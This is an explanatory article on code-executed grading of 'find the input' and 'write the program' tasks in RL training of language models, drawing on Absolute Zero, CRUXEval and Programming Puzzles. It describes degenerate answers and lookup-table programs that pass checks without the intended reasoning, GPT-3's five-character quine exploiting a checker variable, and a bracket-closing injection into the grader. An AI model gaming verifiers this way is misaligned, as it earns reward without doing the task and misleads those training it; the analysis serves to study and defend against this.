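# Non-unique answers and lookup-table programs in reasoning tasks graded by running code

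## How are "find the input" and "write the program" tasks graded by running code?

An execution-graded task is a reasoning exercise for a language model in which a computer grades the answer by running code and comparing results, without a person or second model as judge. In a "find the input" task, the model receives a program and an output, and must find an input that makes the program produce that output. In a "write the program" task, it receives example inputs with their outputs, and must write a program that fits them. Both tasks usually have many acceptable answers, and a model can reach some of them with little of the reasoning the designers intended.

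### One program, three tasks

A program p takes an input i and returns an output o, in symbols o = p(i). Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, treat the three as a triplet (p, i, o) and make a task by hiding one member of it. Take a short Python function that adds up the even numbers in a list:

```python
def f(numbers):
    return sum(n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0)
```

Given the list [3, 4, 7, 2], the function skips 3 and 7 and returns 6. That run is enough for two of the tasks, and the third needs a few more runs.

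| Task | The model sees | The model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | f and the input [3, 4, 7, 2] | the output, 6 |
| Abduction | f and the output 6 | an input for which f returns 6 |
| Induction | pairs such as [3, 4, 7, 2] → 6, [5, 1] → 0 and [8] → 8 | a program that produces these outputs and others like them |

The task names come from logic and fit rather loosely. Deduction here means simulating the program step by step. Abduction means finding an input that would produce the output, which Zhao and colleagues liken to trial and error. Induction means inferring a general program from a handful of cases.

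A deduction task has one right answer if the program always returns the same output for the same input, but an abduction task often has more. The lists [6], [2, 4] and [10, -4, 1] all make f return 6, as do infinitely many others. The full collection is called the preimage set of 6. The list [3, 4, 7, 2] is only the reference input used to build the task, and it can't be identified from the output 6 alone. Any program that sums, counts, sorts or filters discards information in this way.

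Induction allows even more answers, since infinitely many functions fit a given set of pairs, as Zhao and colleagues point out. The function f above is the reference program, but an answer may be longer, shorter or built quite differently and still return the right values.

Abduction and deduction tasks were used for training before *Absolute Zero* appeared in May 2025. *CODEI/O* (2025) converted raw code files to a common format and ran them to obtain input-output pairs. It then had the model DeepSeek-V2.5 predict the input or the output while reasoning in ordinary language, and ran the code again to check the predictions. The CRUXEval benchmark also has separate parts for predicting inputs and outputs.

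### Why let code do the marking?

Much of the interest in these tasks comes from a training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In supervised fine-tuning, the older approach, a model imitates worked solutions that human experts or stronger models have written. RLVR does without the worked solutions. It needs only a task x and a reference answer y\*. The model writes its own reasoning and then an answer y, an automatic check returns a reward r(y, y\*), and training adjusts the model's parameters θ to raise the average reward over the whole collection of tasks:

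J(θ) = E[ r(y, y\*) ]

The reasoning before the answer does not count toward the reward. Training still changes it, because when the answer passes, the update makes the whole response more likely, including the reasoning, whether or not it is sound.

Researchers disagree about how much RLVR teaches a model. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) cites studies which argue that RLVR mostly helps a model produce, in fewer attempts, answers it could already reach with enough of them. The paper's own tests on two models trained with the *Absolute Zero* method also suggest this. The trained models did better when allowed few attempts per problem, and the untrained ones did better when allowed many, though the second difference was not statistically significant. If so, training mainly selects among answers the model already gives occasionally, and it can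 select an easy answer that passes as readily as a laborious one.

Grading by running code avoids a problem with reward models, the usual alternative for open-ended answers. A reward model is a second neural network that scores responses, and a model in training can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues give this as one reason for taking rewards from a code executor. Running a short function also takes very little compute. Execution can handle multiple right answers too, because the verifier, the code that decides whether an answer passes, runs whatever the model submits and checks the result, so it needs no list of acceptable inputs or programs.

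The comparison is exact only if the program behaves the same way every time, so Zhao and colleagues accept only deterministic programs. They ban modules such as `random` and `datetime`, discard any program that raises an error or returns nothing, and run each remaining program twice to check that the outputs match. They chose two runs to save computation, so a program whose output rarely varies could still pass.

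An exact comparison is also only as reliable as the data and the system that runs the code. In *Code-R1*, Liu and Zhang (2025) trained a model on programming problems that clearly outperformed Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, a model trained on far more coding data, much of it unfiltered. They think the difference is likely due to their validated datasets and their sandboxes, the isolated environments in which submitted code runs.

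### The rules of Absolute Zero Reasoner

Zhao and colleagues built Absolute Zero Reasoner to test their approach. A single language model writes all three types of task, solves them, and learns from both roles. The tasks with many right answers appear to contribute a good deal to the result. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 38.4 on mathematics benchmarks when trained on all three types, compared with 33.3 without induction and 32.0 with deduction alone. Averages on coding benchmarks changed by a point or less.

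For deduction, the verifier compares the predicted and true outputs as Python values, so two sets with the same members count as equal even if the members are written in a different order. A text comparison would treat them as different.

For abduction, it runs the program p on the model's input and accepts the answer if p returns the required output o. Zhao and colleagues do not compare the answer with the reference input because p need not be one-to-one. In one example they print, the program takes a list and a target, keeps a running total, and looks for two totals that differ by the target. The required output was 1. The model tried several inputs that failed by its own calculation, then settled on the list [2, -1, 1] with target 1, which passed even though it was not the reference input. The prompt asks for "one possible input" and does not limit how simple that input can be.

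Induction needs more setup. The proposer takes an existing program and writes several inputs for it, 10 in the paper's example, and the executor runs the program on each input to get its output. The solver then sees half of the input-output pairs, 5 in the example, and a short message about the program. The verifier holds out the other half for grading. The solver's prompt includes the requirement that the code produce "the hidden outputs from the hidden inputs".

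The task includes a message because the pairs alone don't determine the program. The proposer may put anything in the message except the program's code, and the validation step does not check its content. In one printed example, the message is only a question about whether the solver can work out the rule. In another, it contains the rule itself, which is to sort the list, multiply the element at index i by n − i, where n is the length of the list, and add up the results. A solver with that message can translate the rule into Python and use the five pairs mainly to check the translation. How much induction an "induction" task requires therefore depends on what the proposer wrote in the message.

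Zhao and colleagues write that the held-out pairs discourage "overfitting through if-else logic", by which they mean a program that checks for each example individually. Such a lookup-table program stores the outputs for particular inputs instead of computing them by a rule. For the even-number function, it would return 6 if the list is [3, 4, 7, 2], 0 if the list is [5, 1], and so on through the shown pairs. It reproduces every shown pair but has no rule for other inputs, so whether it passes depends on how far the held-out pairs differ from the shown ones.

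The paper is inconsistent about which input-output pairs the program must match. Its task description has the program map the remaining, hidden inputs to their outputs, but the formula in its section on answer verification requires all N pairs to match, both shown and held-out. The checking code in the appendix doesn't settle the question. It loops over reference inputs and outputs and adds the result of each comparison to a list, but it doesn't turn the list into a score or show whether the list covers five pairs or ten. The listing's last line also runs the template for deduction instead of induction, presumably by mistake, so the listing may be an illustration and not the script used in training.

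The discrepancy matters little for lookup-table programs if every graded pair must match. A table is right on the shown pairs by construction, so adding them to the test does not help catch it. They would catch only a program that gets the held-out pairs right but fails on a shown one. Partial credit would matter more. If the reward were the fraction of all ten pairs that came out right, a table containing only the five shown pairs would earn half the reward. The paper's text indicates that there is no partial credit, since the verification formula requires every pair to match and the solver's basic reward is either 1 or 0, but the printed code does not settle the question.

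The final reward adds a penalty for bad form to that basic reward:

- 1 for a correct answer
- −0.5 for an answer that is wrong but well-formed
- −1 for an answer with formatting errors

The format rules require the model to put its reasoning and its answer inside separate tags. In *Reproducing Absolute Zero*, Wingard describes a partial reproduction by a team of three, who used a smaller model and only one family of problems, about prime numbers. The solver's accuracy stayed low throughout because the model kept failing to format its responses. A low score can therefore come from misplaced tags as well as from poor reasoning.

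### What a pass leaves open

Every correct answer earns 1, regardless of how much reasoning produced it. Suppose that the even-number function f comes with the output 0. The empty list passes, and a model could offer it simply because the sum of an empty list is zero, without noticing that f ignores odd numbers. Such an answer is degenerate, meaning that it passes the check but avoids the reasoning that the designers meant the task to require. A lookup-table program is degenerate only if it passes the held-out pairs, since otherwise it is simply wrong.

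A model can also produce a correct program after faulty reasoning. In the printed example with the sorted list, the model works through [1, 2, 3, 4] with the multipliers 3, 4, 3 and 0, where the rule gives 4, 3, 2 and 1. It then wrongly treats two of the task's five outputs as errors and changes them, one from 17 to 13 and the other from 5 to 0. Its program still computes the same function as the reference program and would pass on any list of integers. This is very likely because the message had already stated the rule.

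The verifier checks only how an answer behaves on a few cases, or on a single case in abduction, and not the reasoning that produced it. Different reasoning, or hardly any, can lead to the same behaviour on those cases.

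## Which inputs count as right, and which of them are degenerate?

The right answers to an abduction task are the members of the preimage set, which for a program p and an output o is:

p⁻¹(o) = { i : p(i) = o }

Some preimage sets contain almost anything a solver might try. Others contain nothing that anyone could find.

### Size and difficulty

If a program returns the length of a string and the required output is 5, a solver can pass by typing any five letters. Counting only lower-case English letters, there are 26⁵ = 11,881,376 correct inputs. A program that sorts a list returns the required output for any reordering of it. For [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] there are 5! = 120 orderings, including the output itself, so a solver can pass by copying the output. Copying also works for programs that remove duplicates or convert text to lower case, and for any other program that leaves its own results unchanged.

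A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length and is designed to be practically impossible to reverse. Because unlimited inputs share a limited number of codes, a code can have endlessly many preimages, but for a sound hash function nobody knows a way to find one that is much better than guessing. Zhao and colleagues ban the Python modules `hashlib` and `bcrypt`, which provide such functions, from the programs their model proposes. They present the ban as protection for the Python environment, but it also excludes tasks that no solver could do. Programs can still scramble their inputs with ordinary arithmetic.

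The number of members is therefore a poor measure of difficulty by itself. What matters to a solver who guesses is the fraction q of guesses that land in the set. The chance of at least one pass in k independent guesses is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

so with q at 1%, a hundred guesses succeed about 63% of the time. The value of q depends on how the solver guesses as well as on the program. Someone who tries short lists of small numbers will have a different q from someone who tries long random ones.

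A solver who reads the program should do better than one who guesses, but a misreading can make matters worse. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, print this function, with 'hymi' as the required output:

```python
def f(prefix, s):
    return str.removeprefix(prefix, s)
```

Despite the parameter names, the call removes `s` from the start of `prefix`. The input ('hymi', 'x') passes, and so does almost any pair with 'hymi' first, including one with an empty second string. GPT-4 failed the problem in all ten attempts, even though so many inputs pass and it wrote out its reasoning first. Its printed answers include ('p', 'phymi') and ('', 'hymi'), which would be right if the function removed the first string from the second. Gu and colleagues suspect that the name `prefix` caused the mistake.

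### The running-sum example

The program that Zhao and colleagues use to illustrate abduction has a large preimage set with a simple pattern in it. A short version that follows their description is:

```python
def f(numbers, target):
    sums, total = [], 0
    for n in numbers:
        total += n
        sums.append(total)
    for i in range(len(sums)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(sums)):
            if sums[j] - sums[i] == target:
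                return sums[i]
```

The program returns the first running sum that is exactly `target` less than a later one. For the output 1, the model's accepted answer is the list [2, −1, 1] with target 1. Its running sums are 2, 1 and 2. The third is 1 more than the second, so the program returns the second, which is 1.

For any integer t, the list [1, t] with target t is a simpler answer. Its running sums are 1 and 1 + t, which differ by t, so the program returns the first sum, 1. The model's first attempt, [1, 2] with target 1, failed because the sums 1 and 3 differ by 2. The same list with target 2 would have passed. After a few more failures, the model wrote that "no simple example seems to work" and tried a longer list.

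Guessing would also find a passing input fairly soon. If the list holds two digits from 0 to 9 and the target is in the same range, ten of the 1,000 possible inputs pass.

How complicated an input looks is a bad guide to how much reasoning produced it. The pattern ([1, t], t) looks more trivial than [2, −1, 1], but a solver who writes it down on purpose has understood more, because they have seen that the first item fixes the first running sum and the second fixes the gap. The model reached [2, −1, 1] by trial and error, after drawing a false conclusion about simple inputs.

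### From *Programming Puzzles* to CRUXEval

Accepting any input that works predates RLVR. Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues (2021), in *Programming Puzzles*, define a puzzle as a short Python function f and ask for any y that makes f(y) return True. An abduction task fits this form, with f(y) defined as p(y) == o. A puzzle needs no answer key because running f checks any proposed answer. At publication, the collection had 397 problems, ranging from completing "Hello world" to open problems such as factoring large numbers.

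Checking an answer can take far less computation than finding one. Schuster and colleagues show that, when the check has a time limit, deciding whether a puzzle has any answer is NP-complete. An efficient method for all puzzles would therefore also efficiently solve a large class of search problems for which nobody has found such a method. They note that this concerns only the worst case and that many individual puzzles are easy.

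In their experiments, brute-force search was enough to solve over a quarter of the puzzles. The simplest solver tried candidate programs in a fixed order, favouring short ones and constants copied from the puzzle, and solved 38 of 138 puzzles with 10,000 tries each. Codex, OpenAI's code model at the time, solved 127 with the same number of tries, so most of the puzzles needed more than brute-force search.

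CRUXEval came closer to today's abduction tasks. Gu and colleagues had Code Llama 34B write many small Python functions with inputs, ran them to record their outputs, and kept 800 functions of 3 to 13 lines. The input-prediction half of the benchmark asks for any input that produces the recorded output. One function strips every trailing "a" from a string, then every trailing "e", and the required output is "xxxxaa". Copying the output as the input fails because the function would return "xxxx". The reference input is "xxxxaaee", but GPT-4 answered "xxxxaae" and passed.

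GPT-4 was also asked what the function returns for "xxxxaaee" and got it wrong, even though it had found a valid input nearly identical to that string. Across the benchmark, it scored 67% on inputs and 63% on outputs without written reasoning, although Gu and colleagues describe input prediction as the task that needs higher-level understanding. The higher input score may be partly due to inputs having many right answers, but they did not test that. With written reasoning, GPT-4 scored 74.8% on inputs and 81.9% on outputs, a larger gain on outputs, where the task is to follow the program's steps.

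Later work has kept the task largely unchanged. *CodeReasoner* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models on code reasoning, then tests them on finding "a plausible input" for a given output and reports the share of answers that pass. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reuses all three tasks from Zhao and colleagues. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes both halves of CRUXEval but builds only on output prediction, where the answer is unique.

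No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to examine which input a model chooses when several are valid, or how often it chooses a trivial one. The nearest evidence is indirect. Zhao and colleagues report that their model's responses grew longer during training on all three tasks, most of all on abduction, where the model tried one input after another until the output matched. A model that had learned to offer an empty list and stop would not need longer responses. However, a long search can still end in a trivial input, so response length does not show which inputs the model finally gave.

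### Is the answer at fault, or the task?

Empty and minimal inputs are the most obvious candidates for degenerate answers. When the required output is 0, the empty list passes for the even-number function, but it also passes for functions that sum odd numbers, count items or add up squares. This weakness comes mainly from the choice of output, and the person or model who built the task could have avoided it by picking an input with a different output. If the required output were 6, the empty list would fail, although [6] would pass and is hardly more demanding.

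An early return can similarly let a solver skip most of a program. Many functions begin by handling a special case, such as returning an empty list if the input is empty. If the required output is an empty list, the solver can give an empty input and ignore the rest of the code. One CRUXEval function returns 'Half Life' for whole numbers from 1 to 999 and 'Not found' for all others. If the required output is 'Not found', 0 passes, and so does any whole number from 1,000 upwards. GPT-4 repeatedly predicted the wrong output for the input 6173, but Gu and colleagues list the function among those where it failed only at predicting the output, not at predicting an input. Taking the short branch is legitimate, since the solver has to read the program to find it, but the task is flawed if its author wanted to test the longer branch.

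Some programs hardly use their input. In an abduction task that Zhao and colleagues print, the model describes its program as reconstructing a matrix from a jumbled list and requiring "deep algorithmic reasoning". But the code fills a grid with numbers calculated from the list's length and each cell's position, and never reads the items. The required output has 16 numbers, and working through the formula shows that any list of 20 items produces it, including 20 zeros.

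That task is still harder than it looks. Lists of 16 to 24 items all produce a grid of 16 cells, so a solver who matches the length of the output answers with 16 items and fails. Twenty zeros is a complete answer to the program as written, because finding it requires a solver to discover that only the length matters and then work out the length. The flaw is that the program does not do what its comments describe, so the task still tests something, but perhaps not what its label claims.

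Inputs of a type the author never intended expose a fault in the verifier. Schuster and colleagues give a puzzle that asks for a string with 1,000 copies of "o" and no "oo". The intended kind of answer is "ox" repeated 1,000 times. A Python list of 1,000 separate "o" items also passes, because lists have a `count` method too and no item equals "oo", but it doesn't solve the problem of keeping the letters apart.

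A stranger case comes from the same collection. The classic quine challenge is to write a program that prints its own source code, and the puzzle version asks for a string that evaluates to itself:

```python
lambda quine: eval(quine) == quine
```

Schuster and colleagues' solution to the quine puzzle had 88 characters. GPT-3 found one with 5, presumably the word `quine`, which passes. The verifier evaluates the answer where a variable named `quine` holds that answer, so Python looks up the variable and returns the string "quine", which matches. This answer relies on a variable name in the checking code and involves no self-reproducing program, which is a clear sign that the puzzle failed to express the intended challenge.

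### When is a simple input a full solution?

There is a strong case for giving simple inputs full credit, since they satisfy the instructions. CRUXEval accepts any input that works, and in the prompt that Zhao and colleagues give their proposer, the test subject's task is to find "any input that will produce the same function output". Spotting the easy case is often the most intelligent way to handle a program, as with the pattern ([1, t], t). Human experts don't always reason their way to an answer either. For a puzzle about slicing "do" from "hello world" with a start, a stop and a step, the human-written solution in *Programming Puzzles* tries every combination.

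The case against accepting degenerate inputs is that passing with one can be almost no evidence that the solver understood the program. A solver that offers the empty list whenever the required output is 0 will pass on many programs without reading any of them. The list [3, 4, 7, 2] with output 6 is more informative, because functions that add all the numbers, or only the odd ones, return something else for it. An input is better evidence of understanding when plausible misreadings of the program would lead to a different predicted output.

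Both arguments can be right, because whether an input passes depends on the input and the program, but calling it degenerate is a claim about how the solver arrived at it. If one solver writes [] after tracing the loop and another writes it from habit, the verifier receives the same input from both.

In one puzzle from *Programming Puzzles*, the task is to find the point where two lines meet, with the horizontal coordinate given as a fraction. The human-written program computes the fraction from the lines' coefficients and gets [2022, 1]. Two of the trained search models produced programs that contain only the constants 2022 and 1. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have carried out the logical steps implicitly. To test their solvers on new instances, they generated 700 variants of 35 problems that both models had already solved. The two models solved 75% and 79% of the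 variants within 10,000 tries each. Brute-force search solved 62%, so a large part of the models' success needed no understanding of the problem.

An elaborate answer can also avoid the intended reasoning. Codex solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks, which takes 255 moves, too many to find by guessing. It no longer solved the puzzle after Schuster and colleagues renamed the variable `num_disks` to `n` and removed the phrase "bigger disk on top". They suggest that the changes weakened the problem's association with the famous puzzle. The evidence is weak, because Codex had succeeded in only about 0.03% of attempts before the changes. But if they are right, Codex produced a 255-move answer largely by recognizing the puzzle, and no filter for short or simple inputs would have caught it.

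Trivial solutions are a bigger concern in training than in a fixed test. Schuster and colleagues consider a puzzle with an unexpected trivial solution a mistake but not a major problem, since all solvers face the same puzzle and the comparison remains fair. That is reasonable for a fixed test, but in training each pass changes the model. Absolute Zero Reasoner compares each reward with the average for all answers of the same task type and role, not for that particular task. A pass on a trivial abduction task therefore counts as better than average whenever some other abduction answers fail, and the update makes that kind of answer more likely.

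### Defences and their costs

Declared types and preconditions are the simplest protection against degenerate inputs. Python does not enforce type declarations when it runs a function, so Schuster and colleagues added their own check, which rejects the list of 1,000 separate letters. But a strict check also rejects harmless variants, such as a tuple that the function would have handled exactly like a list. Preconditions go further by ruling out particular values, but their author must foresee each trivial case and write the condition correctly. The factoring puzzle in *Programming Puzzles* asks for a divisor d of a 60-digit number n and requires 1 < d < n. An appendix prints a version described as the identical puzzle with a hint added, but its condition is 0 < d < n, so the trivial divisor d = 1 passes.

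A solver can satisfy a condition on size alone without more thought. If the running-sum task required at least five numbers, a solver could write [1, t, 0, 0, 0] with target t, and the program would still return 1 at the first pair it checks.

Another protection is to parse the answer as plain data. The checking code that Zhao and colleagues print pastes the model's text into the call to f and runs the result. An answer could then close the bracket early and add a condition that is always true, which would pass for any program. Their printed examples contain no such answers. Schuster and colleagues did find a handful of answers from GPT-3 and Codex that contained operating-system commands or calls to `eval`, though a brief inspection found no malicious use. A parser that accepts only numbers, strings, lists and similar values prevents answers from running code. But a solver would then have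 to write out a string of a million letters instead of `'a' * 1000000`, and could not give objects of custom classes, which Zhao and colleagues allow in their programs.

Neither of these measures helps when too many inputs give the required output. A task builder can estimate how many do by running the program on random inputs, and discard the task if the number is too high. Schuster and colleagues use a simpler check, an automatic step in puzzle design that tries small integers, common strings and other trivial solutions. CRUXEval has a related filter, which requires a function to use all its arguments, but the matrix program above would pass it just by taking the length of its list.

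If none of 1,000 random inputs passes, the true share of passing inputs is probably below about 0.3%, but only among inputs drawn from the same source. A hash function would look ideal by this test. The filter can also remove easy tasks that a weak model needs early in training. Absolute Zero Reasoner bases the proposer's reward on the solver's success rate over eight attempts, and gives no reward if the solver always succeeds or always fails. It still keeps valid tasks that earn no reward, so the success rate doesn't act as a filter. A high success rate can also mean either that the task is open to guessing or that the solver has learned to do it properly.

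Requiring a unique answer would exclude most programs that sum, count, sort or filter, and proving that no second input exists can be harder than the task itself. Where a task does have a unique answer, the problem seems to disappear. For example, one CRUXEval function follows each character of the input with its lower-case form, so only 'lalak' produces the required output 'llaallaakk', and GPT-4's answer of 'LAK' failed.

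A unique answer does not guarantee difficulty either. Absolute Zero Reasoner starts from a single seed program, the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. Each output has exactly one possible input, which the solver can copy from the question. Another CRUXEval function appends n − 1 items to a list of n items, leaving the original items in place. A nine-item output must therefore come from a five-item input, and a solver can copy the first five items of the output without working out what the function appends.

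A task can instead require one input that produces the right output from several programs. Suppose that a list of four digits must make the even-number function return 6. Of the 10,000 possible lists, 1,320 do. If the largest digit must also be 7, 356 remain, and if the four digits must also add up to 16, 48 remain. The reference input [3, 4, 7, 2] meets all three conditions, so the task has an answer, and the empty list fails all three. Likewise, in the "o" puzzle, "o" repeated 1,000 times meets the first condition but not the second. Such a task is longer, however, and it tests the ability to satisfy several constraints at once as well as understanding of each program. A solver may understand each program and still fail the task.

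The strictest rule accepts only the exact reference input, so it marks some correct answers wrong. It would have rejected [2, −1, 1] in the running-sum task and "xxxxaae" in CRUXEval, although both do what the question asks. For the string of length 5, a solver who understood the program perfectly and picked five letters at random would match the reference once in 11,881,376 attempts on average. When many inputs are valid, a solver can improve on chance only by learning which ones the source of the reference inputs tends to produce. In CRUXEval, that source is Code Llama 34B.

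## When is a lookup table the wrong program?

In an induction task, a solver sees a few input-output pairs and must produce a program that also covers every other input. The pairs don't determine the outputs for those other inputs, because any program that fits the pairs can be changed to return a different value for an unseen input and still fit them. If outputs can be any integer, a single unseen input allows infinitely many functions.

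With a finite domain it is possible to count them. A Boolean function of four bits returns 0 or 1 for each of 2⁴ = 16 inputs, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such functions. Suppose that a solver sees the outputs for 5 of the 16 inputs. Each of the other 11 outputs can still be 0 or 1, which leaves 2¹¹ = 2,048 functions. For a domain of |D| inputs, |Y| possible outputs and n shown pairs, the number left is

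|Y|^(|D| − n)

In the Boolean case, each further pair halves the number of functions that fit, but two remain even after 15 of the 16 rows. The remaining functions split evenly on any unseen row. After five rows, for example, 2,048 functions fit, and 1,024 of them return 1 for any given unseen row while the rest return 0. A solver who prefers one answer needs a reason from outside the pairs, such as a preference for simple programs or a hint about the rule.

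### Grue emeralds and learners that only list

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point in the 1950s with an invented colour word. An object is "grue" if someone observes it before a certain time t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. Every emerald observed before t is both green and grue, so the evidence up to then fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The two claims disagree about every emerald first observed later. A lookup-table program similarly has one behaviour for the inputs on record and another for the rest.

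Goodman argued that the "if" in the definition of "grue" is not what makes the word suspicious, because which words need an "if" depends on the starting vocabulary. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and its mirror image "bleen", "green" needs the condition, since it means grue if first observed before t and bleen otherwise. Similarly, a function that needs a special case in one programming language may be a basic operation in another.

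Goodman favoured words that people had already used in successful predictions, which he called entrenched. Python's `sum`, `sorted` and `len` are entrenched in roughly this sense. A solver who tries them first is guessing that whoever wrote the task used them too.

In the 1960s E. Mark Gold asked what a learner could achieve with an endless supply of examples. *Language Generation in the Limit* restates his model as a game in which an adversary lists the strings of an unknown language one at a time, and an algorithm guesses the language after each. The algorithm identifies the language in the limit if all its guesses are correct from some point on. It doesn't have to detect when it has reached that point.

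A learner that always guesses that the language consists of exactly the strings seen so far is a lookup table. It succeeds on every finite language, because its list is eventually complete, and fails on every infinite one. Gold proved that no learner can identify every language in a collection that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language. To identify the infinite language, a learner has to guess beyond the strings it has seen, but it can then be wrong about a finite language, and no further string will correct the mistake. Gold's result applies even to the regular languages, a simple family that includes all the finite languages and some infinite ones.

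Input-output pairs are more informative than a list of strings, because each pair rules out every other output for that input. A learner can go through a list of candidate programs that always finish running and guess the first one that fits every pair so far. If the right program is on the list, the learner will eventually find it, because each wrong candidate before it fails on some pair. A lookup table is one of these wrong candidates, and the learner rejects it when a new pair contradicts it.

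That guarantee requires an endless sequence of pairs that eventually covers every input, but an induction task gives only about five pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* describes the analysis as one of "dispositions for forming beliefs", so it evaluates a learner's whole method. The entry's supplement, *Basic Formal Definitions*, illustrates the theory with Goodman's riddle, where a sensible method is to predict green until a blue emerald turns up and then switch. This method takes at most one change of mind. A solver in an induction task submits only one program, so it cannot switch.

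### The digit-replacement task

One of the induction tasks that Zhao and colleagues print has a reference program that replaces each digit in a list by another and adds up the results. In condensed form:

```python
def f(numbers):
    replacement = {0: 2, 1: 3, 2: 1, 3: 0, 4: 4}
    return sum(replacement[n] for n in numbers)
```

The proposer wrote ten inputs for it, and the solver would see the first five with their outputs.

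| Shown pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| [0] → 2 | [1, 1, 1] → 9 |
| [1, 2, 3] → 4 | [2, 2, 0, 1] → 7 |
| [4, 1] → 7 | [3, 4, 2] → 5 |
| [2, 1, 0] → 6 | [0, 1, 2, 3, 4] → 10 |
| [3, 0, 2, 4] → 7 | [1, 2, 3, 0, 4] → 10 |

Suppose the solver guesses that each digit has a fixed value and that the function adds the values up. Writing v₀ to v₄ for the five values, the shown pairs become five equations:

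- v₀ = 2
- v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 4
- v₄ + v₁ = 7
- v₂ + v₁ + v₀ = 6
- v₃ + v₀ + v₂ + v₄ = 7

Putting v₀ = 2 into the fourth equation gives v₁ + v₂ = 4, and the second then gives v₃ = 0. The fifth becomes v₂ + v₄ = 5. Subtracting this from the third gives v₁ − v₂ = 2, so v₁ = 3 and v₂ = 1, which leaves v₄ = 4. These are the values in the reference program, and no others satisfy the equations.

A good fit is weak evidence that the rule adds up digit values, because these five equations have exactly one solution whatever the five outputs are. When the outputs are whole numbers, the solution also consists of whole numbers half the time. The values here are the digits 0 to 4 in a different order, which is stronger evidence because it looks like a deliberate substitution.

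A solver who gives up on finding a rule can store the five lists. The most common shown output is 7, so it makes a natural default for everything else:

```python
def f(numbers):
    stored = {
        (0,): 2,
        (1, 2, 3): 4,
        (4, 1): 7,
        (2, 1, 0): 6,
        (3, 0, 2, 4): 7,
    }
    return stored.get(tuple(numbers), 7)
```

Other wrong programs fit the shown pairs without storing a single list. None of the five lists repeats a digit, so a program that counts each different digit only once fits as well. None is empty, so the program could also add a constant to every total. With a constant of 1, the digit values 1, 2, 2, −1 and 4 satisfy all five pairs. And the lists happen to begin with five different digits, so the program can look at the first digit and ignore the rest:

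```python
def f(numbers):
    return [2, 4, 6, 7, 7][numbers[0]]
```

The held-out pairs separate these programs.

| Program | Outputs on the held-out inputs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program | 9, 7, 5, 10, 10 | 5 |
| Each different digit counted once | 3, 6, 5, 10, 10 | 3 |
| Five stored lists, otherwise 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 1 |
| Digit values plus a constant of 1 | 7, 8, 6, 9, 9 | 0 |
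| First digit only | 4, 6, 7, 2, 4 | 0 |

The stored lists match one held-out pair by luck, and a program that actually computes a sum matches none. If every held-out pair must match, only the reference program passes, but how reliable this test is depends on which inputs are held out.

The right answer contains a table with five entries, one for each digit from 0 to 4, which is as many entries as there are shown pairs. Because digits recur, these entries cover lists of any length. The entry for 1, for example, is used for three of the shown lists and for any new list containing a 1. The program that stores whole lists has an entry for a new input only if the whole list recurs. To handle all 781 lists of at most four digits from 0 to 4, including the empty list, it would need either an entry or a default that happens to be right for each one.

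### Four forms of lookup-table program

Let the shown pairs be (i₁, o₁) to (iₙ, oₙ). A program can store their outputs in several ways.

| Form | Result for a shown input | Result for any other input |
|---|---|---|
| Full enumeration | the stored output | nothing, or an error |
| Enumeration with a default | the stored output | one fixed value |
| Rule with patched exceptions | the rule's result, or a stored output where the rule would be wrong | the rule's result |
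| Enumeration disguised as a rule | the stored output whose label matches the input's | the stored output of whichever example has the same label |

The first-digit program belongs in the last row. It computes a label from the input, here the first digit, and uses that label to look up a stored output. No two of the shown lists have the same label, so each of the program's five numbers is the answer to one example. The label can also be a remainder, the length of a string or a sum of character codes, and the resulting code may look like arithmetic.

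A table of outputs is the right program if it meets two conditions. Every input that the task allows must have an entry, and the reference program must return the same output for all inputs that share an entry. Full enumeration meets the second condition because each input has its own entry, but it usually fails the first. Adding a default covers the missing inputs but gives them all the same output, and their correct outputs usually differ. The first-digit program covers every non-empty list but fails the second condition because [1, 2, 3] and [1, 1, 1] share an entry, and their correct outputs are 4 and 9. The replacement table meets both conditions when applied to single digits.

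These conditions refer to the reference program, which the solver can't see. The first-digit program would have produced the same five shown pairs, and if it had been the reference program, adding up digit values would have been the mistake. Reading an answer's code can show that it stores outputs, but whether storing them was wrong depends on the inputs it still has to handle.

### Truth tables, taxes and plurals

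A complete table for a finite domain is a correct program. For example, a truth table with all 16 rows of a four-bit function is right on every input. If the solver saw all 16 rows, the task is at fault because it left nothing to infer. A solver who saw only five rows and wrote out all 16 had to infer or guess the other 11. They may have worked out that the function returns 1 when the input has an odd number of ones, in which case the table is a longer way of writing that rule.

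Tax brackets show that a table can cover unlimited inputs. Suppose income is taxed at 10% up to 10,000 and at 20% above that. The tax on 15,000 is 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000, and the tax on 20,000 is 3,000. A table of the two rates works for every income because the rate is constant within each bracket. A solver who sees only these two incomes and their taxes could instead write a program that returns 2,000 for any income below 17,500 and 3,000 for any income above it. This program also uses brackets, but it only stores the two example answers and is wrong for every other income, because the tax owed changes within each bracket.

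English plurals need stored exceptions. A program that adds "s" but stores "children" for "child" and "mice" for "mouse" has a patched rule. The patches are justified because no spelling rule produces those forms, and the stored words will recur in new texts, as the digits did. But storing "boxes", "buses" and "dishes" as exceptions would be a mistake, because words ending in "x", "s" or "sh" usually take "es", and a program that stored only those three would still get "foxes" and "brushes" wrong. With only a few examples, a solver may not be able to tell whether an odd case is a true exception or the first sign of a second rule.

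### Length as a criterion

A common way to make "simple" precise is description length, the length of the shortest text that reproduces the data. For a program with exceptions, the total is:

length of the program + length of the list of cases it gets wrong

A lookup table grows with every example it stores, while a rule stays the same length however many examples it covers. Written on one line each, the program with five stored lists takes 95 characters and the digit-replacement rule takes 47:

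```python
return sum([2, 3, 1, 0, 4][n] for n in numbers)
```

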